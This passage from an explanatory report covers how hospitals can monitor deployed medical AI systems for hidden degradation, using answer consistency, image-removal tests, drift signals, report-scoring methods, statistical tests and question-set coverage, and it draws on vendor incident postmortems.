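A system that is right 55% of the time gives matching answers in 50.5% of pairs (0.3025 + 0.2025), while one that is wrong 98% of the time does so in 96.1% (0.0004 + 0.9604). An operator who preferred the more consistent system would choose the one that is almost always wrong. The agreement rate is the same for accuracy p and 1 − p, so no number of repetitions can distinguish a system that is right 98% of the time from one that is wrong 98% of the time.

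Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured how common such errors are. They asked open-weight models each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, gives the share of wrong answers that an operator could find by looking for inconsistency.

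| Model and temperature | Test | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Errors that inconsistency reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, 0.3 | General | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 1.0 | General | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| MedLlama3, 0.3 | Medical | 71% | 24% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B, 0.7 | Medical | 47% | 13% | 25% | 15% | 54% |
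| BioMistral 7B, 0.3 | Medical | 25% | 49% | 12% | 14% | 22% |

BioMistral gave consistent answers to about three-quarters of the medical questions, and two-thirds of those answers were wrong. Llama-3.3 70B had the same average accuracy at both temperatures tested, but inconsistency revealed four times as many of its errors at the higher temperature. It may therefore be worth testing consistency at a higher temperature than the one used with patients. These are older open-weight models, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

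Inconsistency reveals some kinds of error better than others. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models in a preregistered study. They collected ten answers to each question and measured disagreement among them as entropy. They then calculated the AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a right one. The AUC was 0.73 on LongHealth, which asks about long patient records, and 0.69 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, but only 0.58 on PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, and 0.56 on a task about where emergency patients should go next.

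The tasks differ in how often the errors repeat. On LongHealth, the models' repeated answers agreed at a rate of 0.94 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong. On the emergency task, the rates were 0.83 and 0.79, so right and wrong answers looked almost equally stable. Eryılmaz and colleagues, whose preprint is still under review, conclude that disagreement detects arbitrary errors but misses confident, reproducible ones, which they consider the most worrying clinically. On free text, grouping answers by meaning and by fixed rules gave similar AUCs of 0.692 and 0.686.

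Agreement among a model's answers is not necessarily a better guide to correctness when the model is more capable or more deliberate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a university course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often but was about equally accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy.

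Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, offers a partial explanation. He compared two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with their reasoning mode on and off. The weights stayed the same, so only the written reasoning differed. To see whether errors repeat, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a question coincide:

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

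where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If four of six wrong answers say "rest" and two say "take ibuprofen", the chance is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, typically by about 0.13. It also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore improved the answers but made the remaining errors harder to find by repetition. None of the benchmarks was specifically medical. Althoubi also cites earlier work in which semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for errors that did not. Semantic entropy did worse than random guessing on the repeated errors because answers that never vary look more certain than a typical right answer.

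A hospital could look for such errors by comparing its chatbot's answers with those of a second vendor's chatbot. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. But their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if both learned from similar texts. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether logical consistency protects against medical errors. They used clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that a language model made a mistake, and counted how often each of their ten models repeated it. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark performance. With ten models, this is evidence of an association and does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to choose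 between two vendors on consistency alone.

### Stable answers that ignore the image

An image model can be perfectly consistent because its answers don't depend on the image. If it answers "yes" to every question about a pleural effusion, rewording the question will never change the answer. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for this behaviour in five versions of medical models that answer yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They reworded each question and asked it with and without the image. They called an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same under every rewording and when the image was removed.

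On PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, the model LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of only 1.5%, yet 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous" in this sense. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 81%. The dangerous answers also had low entropy, which made them look trustworthy, so a check of accuracy, consistency and confidence would have favoured this model.

Training a model to answer consistently can make its answers depend less on the input. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give the same answer to reworded questions and tested it on a balanced set of 98 X-rays. The flip rate, which measures how often rewording changed the answer, fell from 42.9% without this training to 4.1% with the most extensive version. But the share of "dangerous" answers, which stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed, rose from 25.5%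 to 78.6%. Part of this rise follows from the definition, because only consistent answers can count as "dangerous". Even among the consistent answers, though, the share that stayed the same without the image rose from 45% to 82%.

They recommend that anyone who checks consistency should also ask each question without the image, which takes one extra run per question and no reference answers. To validate this test, they tried replacing the image with a black square or another patient's X-ray.

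Between 97% and 100% of the "dangerous" answers stayed the same when the image was replaced with a black one, and 78% to 97% stayed the same when it was swapped for another image. Among consistent answers that did depend on the image in the removal test, 26% to 77% stayed the same after a swap.

An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the image. Suppose a model reads every X-ray in PadChest perfectly but guesses "yes" when it has no image. Its answers would match that guess in 81% of cases, because "yes" is correct that often. The recommended rule of flagging any model with more than 50% "dangerous" answers would flag this model even though it reads every image correctly. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is well above 81%, but its probabilities shifted when the image was removed, so it made some use of the image. A better test would replace an X-ray that shows an effusion with one that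 doesn't, so that the correct answer changes. A radiologist would have to confirm the finding in only a few pairs of images.

The same idea works for text. Cocchieri and colleagues hid the medical question and showed three models only the answer options. The models still typically chose correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every version of the options, they scored below 10%. A demanding consistency test can therefore expose some shortcuts, even though rewording alone could not expose LLaVA-Rad's. The hospital could also remove the patient's details from a stored question and see whether the chatbot's advice changes.

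### Accuracy that collapses during a conversation

A chatbot can also become consistently wrong within one conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), language models had to keep track of changing information, such as a budget or the contents of several warehouses, over 100 turns. Each turn brought new events and a question with an exact answer. Şenol also collected repeated replies from GPT-4o-mini, and so could measure its consistency as the conversation grew.

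The model's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in turns 81 to 100. Over the same period, "stability", the textual similarity of the repeated replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Stability can rise even when the final answers differ. Agreement between the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of the drop in accuracy came before agreement had changed much. During turns 6 to 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong total can reason coherently and repeatedly from it.

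When the model instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, its accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.65, so the later questions were not impossible. The summary also shortened the text and removed the model's earlier replies, and the study does not show which of these differences mattered most.

Şenol then tested whether any of his signals could warn of a decline without too many false alarms. To pass, a signal had to raise an alarm before accuracy itself did, and do so for different models. None passed, partly because accuracy began to fall from the first turn, which left no healthy period to serve as a baseline. A single conversation also contains too little information. Even an operator who knew whether each answer was right, and averaged 20 answers at a time, could reliably detect only a fall of at least 24 percentage points from 80%. Pooling 18 conversations would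 reduce that minimum to about 5 points.

The experiment therefore does not prove that consistency is useless for monitoring. Şenol measured repeated replies over the 100 turns in only one model, did not test semantic entropy, and used arithmetic instead of medical advice. He suggests comparing a reply from late in a conversation with the reply to the same request without the history. The hospital could do this by sending the chatbot a short summary of the patient's symptoms in a new conversation and checking whether the advice matches.

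### Consistency as a screen

Eryılmaz and colleagues accept these failures but still defend consistency checks. They recommend using disagreement to choose which answers to review, never to prove that an answer is correct. When they set aside the half of the questions with the most disagreement, accuracy on the rest rose by 10.2 points on LongHealth and 10.3 on BioASQ, but by only 4.9 on PubMedQA and 4.3 on the emergency task. All four gains were larger than those from setting aside half the questions at random.

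Pinhanez and colleagues' results support the same defence. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3.3 70B answered 6% of the general questions inconsistently. About two-thirds of these were wrong, compared with only about 17% of the consistent ones. A reviewer would therefore find errors roughly four times as quickly among the inconsistent answers as among the consistent ones, but reviewing only the inconsistent answers would miss 80% of the errors. A hospital that uses inconsistency as a filter should also have clinicians read a random sample of the consistent answers to estimate how many errors the filter misses.

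The case for screening depends on the system being right more often than not. If it is mostly wrong about some topic, its most consistent answers on that topic may be the most likely to be wrong.

### When a change in consistency calls for review

A contradiction on a critical question deserves immediate review, whether or not the March version had the same one. If repeated runs of the calf question produce both "come in today" and "rest at home", some patients are getting wrong advice.

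Staff should review a fall in consistency across the whole list if it exceeds the usual variation between runs. They should first check whether someone has raised the temperature. If not, they should start with the questions whose answers used to agree and now conflict. The fall alone does not show that the chatbot has got worse. For example, a system that goes from giving the same wrong answer 98% of the time to giving the right answer 55% of the time has become much more accurate, even though its answers are much less consistent.

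A rise in agreement is easier to overlook because it looks like an improvement. Suppose the chatbot said "yes" to the calf question 90% of the time at baseline and now says "no" 98% of the time. Agreement between pairs of answers has risen from 82% to 96.1%, but the advice has reversed. The hospital should therefore record the most common answer as well as how often the answers agree, and review any question whose most common answer has changed. It should also review questions that used to get mixed answers and now consistently get the same one, because that answer may be wrong.

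A rise in consistency also needs attention when the same answer spreads to questions that should have different answers. A chatbot that has begun to say "yes" to everything will give perfectly consistent answers when questions are repeated or reworded. Linked questions can reveal the problem, because the chatbot will say "yes" both when asked whether a patient needs care today and when asked whether the same patient can safely wait a week. If consistency rises after a vendor has trained an image model to give stable answers, staff should repeat the image-removal and image-swap tests before treating the rise as an improvement.

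## Asking the same questions about live cases

Stored questions cannot reveal a change in the patients, so a hospital also has to look at live cases. Suppose its AI system reads chest X-rays and answers a short set of questions about each new one, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" The hospital can track how often the answer is "yes", how confident the system is, and how often a second reader agrees. None of this requires reference answers, but all three measures can change for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

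### Why the share of "yes" answers rises

The system reports an effusion in 8% of X-rays one month and 12% the next. If the hospital takes 200 X-rays a month, these are 16 and 24 cases, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. With 1,000 X-rays a month, that probability is about 0.3%, so something has probably changed.

The change could be in the patients or in the system. Let π be the share of patients who have an effusion, s the share of effusions that the system finds, and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of X-rays without an effusion that get a "yes". Then

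share of "yes" answers = π · s + (1 − π) · f.

Suppose π is 5%, s is 84% and f is 4% in the first month. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the system says "yes" to 42 of the 50 with an effusion and to 38 of the 950 without one, 80 in all. If a new heart-failure ward doubles π to 10%, the system finds 84 effusions and gives 36 false positives, for a total of 120 "yes" answers. If the patients stay the same but a vendor's update raises f to 8.2%, the system finds 42 effusions and gives 78 false positives, which is also 120.

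A stored question set can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the hospital has kept 500 X-rays from the first month, along with the system's answers to them. If only the patients have changed, the system should give the same 500 answers again. If the update has raised the false-positive rate, about 20 answers will switch from "no" to "yes". A set of 50 X-rays would be less reliable, with a 13% chance that none of its answers would switch.

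A system can get worse on live cases while its answers on the stored ones stay the same. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images the system often misreads, false positives may double on live cases, but the stored X-rays, which came from the old scanner, will still get their usual answers.

| What happened | Live answers that are "yes" | Stored answers that change | "Yes" answers that are correct |
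|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | None | 52.5% |
| Twice as many patients have an effusion | 12% | None | 70% |
| An update doubles the false positives | 12% | About 20 of 500 | 35% |
| A new scanner doubles the false positives | 12% | None | 35% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the last column, which the hospital can't fill in without reference answers, but it needs only a few. If a radiologist checked 40 of the X-rays that got a "yes", we would expect about 28 to show an effusion if the patients had changed, and about 14 if the scanner was the cause.

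### Monitoring the images or the answers

Staff could also look for the new scanner directly by monitoring the images. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this kind, compared each 30-day window of chest X-rays with a reference period. It tracked the information stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the scanner's manufacturer), a compressed numerical description of the image, and the AI model's output scores. It then combined these into one number.

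The combined number broadly followed the model's accuracy in tests on PadChest X-rays, but the main test made this easier. To simulate a decline, Soin and colleagues replaced the normal X-rays with ones where the model had given low scores to diseases that were present or high scores to diseases that were absent. Because they chose these X-rays partly by the model's scores, a monitor that tracks scores was likely to react. They also used labelled data to set the weight of each signal, so the method needs reference answers during setup, though not once it is in use.

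In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared input signals with output signals more directly. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and in effect asked it the same question about every image, which was whether the tissue showed a tumour. The model compared each image with one description of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue, then turned the two similarities into probabilities.

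The images were small patches of microscope slides from five hospitals in the public Camelyon17 dataset. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their 33,560 patches served as the reference. The fourth and fifth hospitals each used a different scanner and supplied 34,904 and 85,054 patches. The model stayed the same throughout. From each of these two hospitals, Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumours, and measured how far each batch lay from the reference. They expressed this distance as a multiple of the distance for ordinary batches from the reference hospitals.

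They also computed a confidence index, which needs no labels. If pᵢ is the probability of a tumour that the model gives to patch i, then

C = (2/n) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|.

A patch with a probability of 0.80 contributes 0.60 to this average, while an undecided 0.47 contributes only 0.06.

| Measure, compared with the reference hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift (MMD and Wasserstein distance) | About 25 times the baseline | About 25 times the baseline |
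| Image shift (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times the baseline | About 270 times the baseline |
| Change in the confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The images had shifted greatly at both hospitals, but the model got worse at only one. The shift, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was twice as large at the hospital where performance slightly improved. An operator who relied on image shift would have raised two equally urgent alarms or, worse, investigated the wrong hospital first. The confidence index moved in the same direction as performance at both hospitals, as did a second version of the index based on entropy.

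Guan and Zhou conclude that image shift is useful as an early warning and that confidence is a more direct sign of degradation. The study supports the first claim better than the second. One hospital had a large shift and no decline in performance, which is enough to show that a shift does not always mean degradation. But the 20 batches from each hospital came from the same pool of patches, so the evidence for the confidence index comes from two hospitals, not 40 independent tests. The size of the change in confidence also did not match the size of the change in performance.

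The fixed proportion of tumours also matters, because it would vary in live use. Suppose a model gives every tumour patch a probability of 0.7 and every normal patch 0.1, so that it separates them perfectly. If half the patches show tumours, the index is 0.60. If only 10% do, it is 0.76. This increase of 0.16 is larger than any change in the study, although the model gives each kind of patch the same probability in both cases. A hospital whose mix of patients varies would therefore have the same difficulty interpreting confidence as it would interpreting the share of "yes" answers.

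A model can also be wrong with high confidence. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) cites earlier findings that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when they make mistakes. If a new scanner caused the X-ray system to report nonexistent effusions with high confidence, the confidence index would rise.

Calibration can reduce this problem. A calibrated system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) builds on this idea with MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately. This matters in medicine, where diseases are usually rare and a single correction for all answers would mostly reflect the healthy cases. However, calibration requires labelled cases, and a new scanner may make both the answers and the calibration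 less reliable.

### Agreement with a second reader

A second AI model can answer the same questionnaire. If both models answer "yes" more often and still agree on individual X-rays, a change in the patients is the more likely explanation. If only one model answers "yes" more often, its vendor may have updated it. The hospital should compare the answers X-ray by X-ray, because two models can each answer "yes" for 8% of X-rays without any overlap.

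*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) extends this by using five extra models to check a system that detects bleeding in the brain. Each model reads the same scan, and the radiologist can use the percentage that agree with the main system to help judge how much to trust its result. This provides warnings about individual patients, which a monthly rate cannot do.

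Agreement can also be tracked over time. In *Ensuring Real-Time Reliability*, Khubchandani, Venugopal and colleagues ran three commercial models on 3,993 chest X-rays taken at one clinic over several months that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After the pandemic began, the main model's predictions diverged significantly from those of one of the other two, and all three models' predictions moved away from their own earlier averages. The researchers take this as a sign that the main model needed attention. But their abstract reports no accuracy figures, so the rise in disagreement doesn't show which model got worse, or whether any did. The pandemic changed the mix of patients, and models that agree on familiar cases may differ on unfamiliar ones. At least one of the researchers works for CARPL.ai, a company in the field.

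### Questionnaires for generated reports

Some systems write a whole radiology report instead of answering "yes" or "no". The hospital can still use a questionnaire if a judge model reads each report and fills it in. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReportQA*, developed a detailed version of this for reports on X-rays and CT scans:

1. Radiologists draw up a hierarchy of findings and a list of 15 attributes, such as location, size and severity.
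2. A language model extracts the findings and attributes from a radiologist's reference report.
3. Templates turn these into multiple-choice questions, including questions about findings that are absent.
4. The judge model tries to answer each question without any report and then with the reference report. The method discards questions that the judge can answer without a report, and those that it often gets wrong with one.
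5. The judge answers the remaining questions from the AI-generated report, with "insufficient information" as an option.

This produced about 660,000 questions for 6,857 reports, or nearly 100 per report. The final score is the harmonic mean of two scores. The first is for including the findings that the report should contain, and the second falls as the report adds false findings. A report with 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second gets 0.45, so thoroughness can't make up for invented findings.

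Two radiologists counted the errors in 100 chest X-ray reports. The score's correlation with the number of errors was 0.45, compared with 0.42 for GREEN, the next best method. With so few reports, that difference could easily be due to chance, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in errors unexplained.

The questions also revealed weaknesses that a single score would hide. The AI systems were fairly good at stating whether a finding was present, but typically had near-zero accuracy on its margin or how long it had been there. When Shi and colleagues withheld the image, models that wrote whole reports tended to describe most findings as absent, while models that answered direct questions leaned slightly towards "present". A hospital should therefore not compare rates from generated reports with rates from direct questions. If the share of reports that mention an effusion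 falls, one possible cause is that the system has fallen back on standard phrases about a normal chest.

ReportQA cannot score a live report on its own, because it takes both the questions and the correct answers from a radiologist's report, which doesn't exist yet when the AI system writes the draft. The hospital could wait and use the version the radiologist corrects and signs as the reference. But a radiologist who starts from the draft may overlook findings the draft missed, which would make the draft look better than it was. The hospital could also ask a fixed list of questions about every report and track the answers, which would reveal changes but not errors. To look for errors straight away, it needs other evidence to compare the report with.

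#### RadRef

RadRef compares the report with another model's reading of the X-ray. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, put two opposed questions about each of 69 findings to a vision-language model, such as "Is an effusion present?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?" If p and q are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, the estimated probability that the finding is present is

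I = (p + 1 − q) / 2.

A model that says "yes" to both questions with probability 0.9 gets an I of 0.5, so a habit of saying "yes" does not count as evidence. A different model also writes five free descriptions of the X-ray. If the share of descriptions that mention the finding is higher than I, that share replaces I.

A language model then records whether the report asserts, denies or omits each finding. An assertion scores I − 0.75, a denial scores 0.25 − I, and an omission scores zero. RadRef gives more weight to findings that matter for the patient's complaint and to those the image model predicts with high confidence. It divides the weighted total by the highest total possible for that X-ray, so a report that omits a clear finding scores lower than it would have by stating that finding correctly.

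In one example, the value of I was 0.80 for an effusion and 0.36 for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The radiologist's report mentioned the effusion, which added 0.05 to its score before weighting. The AI-generated report left out the effusion and reported the widening, which lost it 0.39. Across all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and the AI-generated one 0.04.

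Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on 200 reports for 50 X-rays, in which six radiologists had counted the errors. When RadRef gave two reports on the same X-ray different scores, it ranked them in the same order as the radiologists 73.1% of the time. GREEN, which needs a reference report, reached 73.9%. But RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 61.8% of pairs. If ties count as half right, its agreement falls to 64.3%.

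In a second test, two radiologists marked the errors in 100 AI-generated reports and in the 100 reports that radiologists had written on the same X-rays. When RadRef ranked the two reports on each X-ray by omissions, its rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.295 with the radiologists' rankings, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. But when its main score ranked pairs of AI-generated reports by false findings, it agreed with the two radiologists only 50% and 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. A separate count of assertions that the image model confidently contradicted agreed with them 53% and 62% of the time.

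RadRef ignores which side a finding is on, how severe it is and whether it has changed since the last X-ray. In a larger set, it also scored 23.4% of radiologists' own reports lower than an empty report. Its results depend heavily on the image model. With a smaller model from the same family, agreement on the first test fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, worse than guessing. A hospital that uses RadRef therefore has to keep the same image model, as it would a judge model.

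#### RadFlag

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) compares a report with other reports that the same system writes about the same X-ray, so it needs no second reading of the image. The system generates one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one, and GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first. If the count is below a threshold, the method flags the sentence as a likely hallucination, meaning a claim that the image does not support. The threshold was six for a system called MedVersa.

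RadFlag flagged 201 sentences in 208 MedVersa reports, and 147 of them (73%) were hallucinated. It missed another 375 hallucinated sentences, so it caught only 28%. On a second system, RaDialog, it caught 24%, and 71% of its flags were correct. The flags were more useful for whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the other 151.

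RadFlag did well on sentences about medical devices and bones but poorly on those about the lungs, the heart and the pleura, where it flagged similar numbers of true and false sentences, so it would be a weak check on the effusion question. It also cannot detect omissions, because it only examines sentences in the report. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RadFlag assumes a system is less confident when it is wrong, and errors that repeat across samples violate this assumption.

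The figures are also uncertain. GPT-4 flagged the sentences and also compared them with reference reports to decide which were hallucinated. Its decisions matched those of clinicians 84% of the time. If it made the same mistakes in both steps, RadFlag could look more accurate than it is. Setting the thresholds also required reference reports for 300 X-rays.

A hospital could track the share of flagged sentences over time, but that share would change little if the model's reports got worse. About 37% of the MedVersa sentences were hallucinated, and RadFlag flagged 14% of all sentences. If hallucinations rose to 50% and RadFlag detected the same proportion of them, the flagged share would rise only to about 17%. The share might even fall if the new errors appeared in every sample.

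### Tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that a hospital should not treat a shift in its data as evidence of a decline. They propose separate tests for the two, each with a stated false-alarm rate and a stated chance of missing a real change. Let F₀ and F₁ be the distributions of the cases before and after deployment, and M₀ and M₁ the system's performance on them. The null hypotheses are

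F₀ = F₁ for the data, and M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ for performance,

where τ is the largest drop that clinicians would accept. Both are two-sample tests, which compare a sample from before with one from after, and permutation can supply the p-values. The hospital tests the data first. If they have shifted, it tests performance, and if that has fallen, it looks for the groups of patients affected.

They propose this because clinicians now check an AI's average performance by hand from time to time, so patients may come to harm before anyone notices a decline, and an average can hide a decline in one group. A hospital could instead let the model keep learning from new cases, but that requires frequent labels and leaves auditors without a fixed version to examine. Tests with known error rates also fit the FDA's guidelines, which call for statistically valid monitoring of performance in use.

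The pathology study shows why the two tests have to be separate. A test of the images would correctly detect a shift at both hospitals, however strict its false-alarm rate, but would still mislead readers about the fifth hospital. Large samples make this problem worse because the data test has no equivalent of τ. With 100,000 X-rays in each period, a rise in "yes" answers from 8.0% to 8.3% has a p-value of about 0.014, although few clinicians would care about so small a change.

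A test of performance needs reference answers for at least some live cases, as Dolin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 85% and the system has slipped to 80%. The hospital would need about 340 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It can need fewer if staff first label the most informative cases, such as those the model is least certain about. Some of the sample should still be random, to catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Staff can also use data that are easier to obtain, such as billing codes, in place of a diagnosis, but these add errors of their own and can become less reliable over time.

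The tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent, which is not true if the same patient has several X-rays in a month. Dolin and colleagues restrict their framework to predictive models, so it covers the X-ray questionnaire but not the chatbot or the report generator. The hospital could still use the performance test for those systems if clinicians marked a random sample of each period's replies or reports as acceptable or unacceptable.

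## Faults that a fixed question set misses

A stored question can reveal a fault only if the fault affects its answer. Suppose a vendor's update makes the hospital's chatbot give bad advice to patients on dialysis, who send 0.5% of its messages. If no stored question mentions dialysis, every answer may match the baseline while those patients are at risk. The chance of missing such a fault depends on how many questions are on the list and how the staff chose them.

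### The chance of hitting a fault

Let f be the share of requests that a fault affects and n the number of stored questions. If the questions are a random sample of real requests, each one escapes the fault with probability 1 − f. The chance that the fault affects at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 0.5% of questions, a set of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one affected question, and a set of about 600 has a 95% chance. For a fault that affects a fraction f of questions, a 95% chance takes about 3/f questions, because the chance that a set of n questions includes no affected ones is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

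The same formula limits what a hospital can conclude from a month with no detected faults. If 600 random questions reveal no faults, and any fault they triggered would have been visible, staff can be 95% confident that no fault affects more than 0.5% of requests. In a chatbot that answers 10,000 messages a month, a fault at that limit could still produce 50 bad replies a month.

Repeating the questions helps catch only some faults. If the chatbot mishandles every message about dialysis, asking the same 100 questions each week never raises the chance of catching the fault above 39%, because the list either includes a question about dialysis or doesn't. If the fault is in one of the vendor's servers, each request has a new chance of reaching that server, so asking 100 questions six times is as good as asking 600 once.

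A hit also has to change the answer noticeably. If q is the chance that it does, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. If one hit in five is noticeable, 600 questions give a 45% chance instead of 95%, and the hospital would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. The value of q depends partly on how staff compare the answers. If they record only whether each reply advises same-day care, they will miss a wrong dose in the same reply.

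None of these figures hold if staff write the questions. People tend to think of common complaints and describe them clearly, one at a time, whereas a patient may write "leg big since op, also out of the blue pills". If a fault affects only messages like that, 600 clearly written questions may have no chance of revealing it. Staff who know where the chatbot is weak may have a better chance of finding a fault than the formula gives, but they can't calculate how much better. Similar questions also reduce the chance of finding a fault. If 100 questions cover ten topics and a fault affects whole topics, the hospital in effect has only ten questions, and its chance of finding the fault falls from 39% to 5%.

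Professional testers' question sets can also miss faults. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited most final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations the company ran. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

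### Rare groups of patients

A random sample contains few questions from small groups. Of 600 random messages, about three would come from dialysis patients. If the fault affects one in ten of their messages, it affects 0.05% of all messages (f = 0.05%), and the sample has a 26% chance of including at least one affected message. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 questions.

Sampling the group separately takes far fewer questions. If a fault affects one in ten messages from dialysis patients, a random sample of thirty of their messages has a 96% chance of including at least one affected message. The hospital could do this for twenty groups with 600 questions, as many as in the random list. It would have to analyse each group on its own, and weight the groups by their share of real traffic before calculating an overall figure. The method works only for groups that somebody has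 thought of and the hospital can identify from its records.

### Long conversations and tools

Stored questions are usually short and self-contained, so adding more of them does not reveal faults that appear only later in a conversation. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to save computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, and the assistant kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

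A list of single questions, each asked in a new session, could not have revealed this bug in Claude Code's handling of sessions. Replaying long conversations directly to the model would not have revealed it either, because the API worked normally. A tester would have had to use Claude Code itself, leave a session idle for over an hour and then ask several follow-up questions.

The programming assistant Codex had a more gradual problem. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that a growing share of sessions used them. Users could therefore get worse results on average even if the software handled each compaction as well as before. A fixed set of short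 questions would not show this decline, because short questions don't trigger compaction.

A fixed question set can also miss changes in how an assistant uses its tools, because the assistant can work less carefully and still reach the usual answer. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account broadly fits the symptoms she described but does not confirm all her claims. A medical chatbot might stop looking up a patient's medicines before it replies. If the invented patients in the fixed questions take nothing unusual, its answers would stay the same, so the hospital should record the lookups as well as the replies.

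The hospital could store whole conversations, but they are hard to keep the same between tests because each message from the invented patient has to fit what the chatbot has just said. If the June version no longer asks about fever, the scripted reply "No, no fever" makes little sense. Staff can also store the chatbot's earlier replies and ask only for the next one, which keeps the input the same but may bypass the software that manages the session. A few conversations with stored replies and a few without would cover more than many of either kind.

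### Faults on some servers or at some hours

A vendor may run one model on thousands of machines, and a fault may affect only some of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults. Three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025 and affected several of its Claude models.

| Bug | When | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones |
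| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | From late August; withdrawn 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The rate also depended on where customers accessed the model. The last column of the next table applies the coverage formula, assuming that each request had an independent chance of going to the wrong server.

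| Service and time | Share of Sonnet 4 requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
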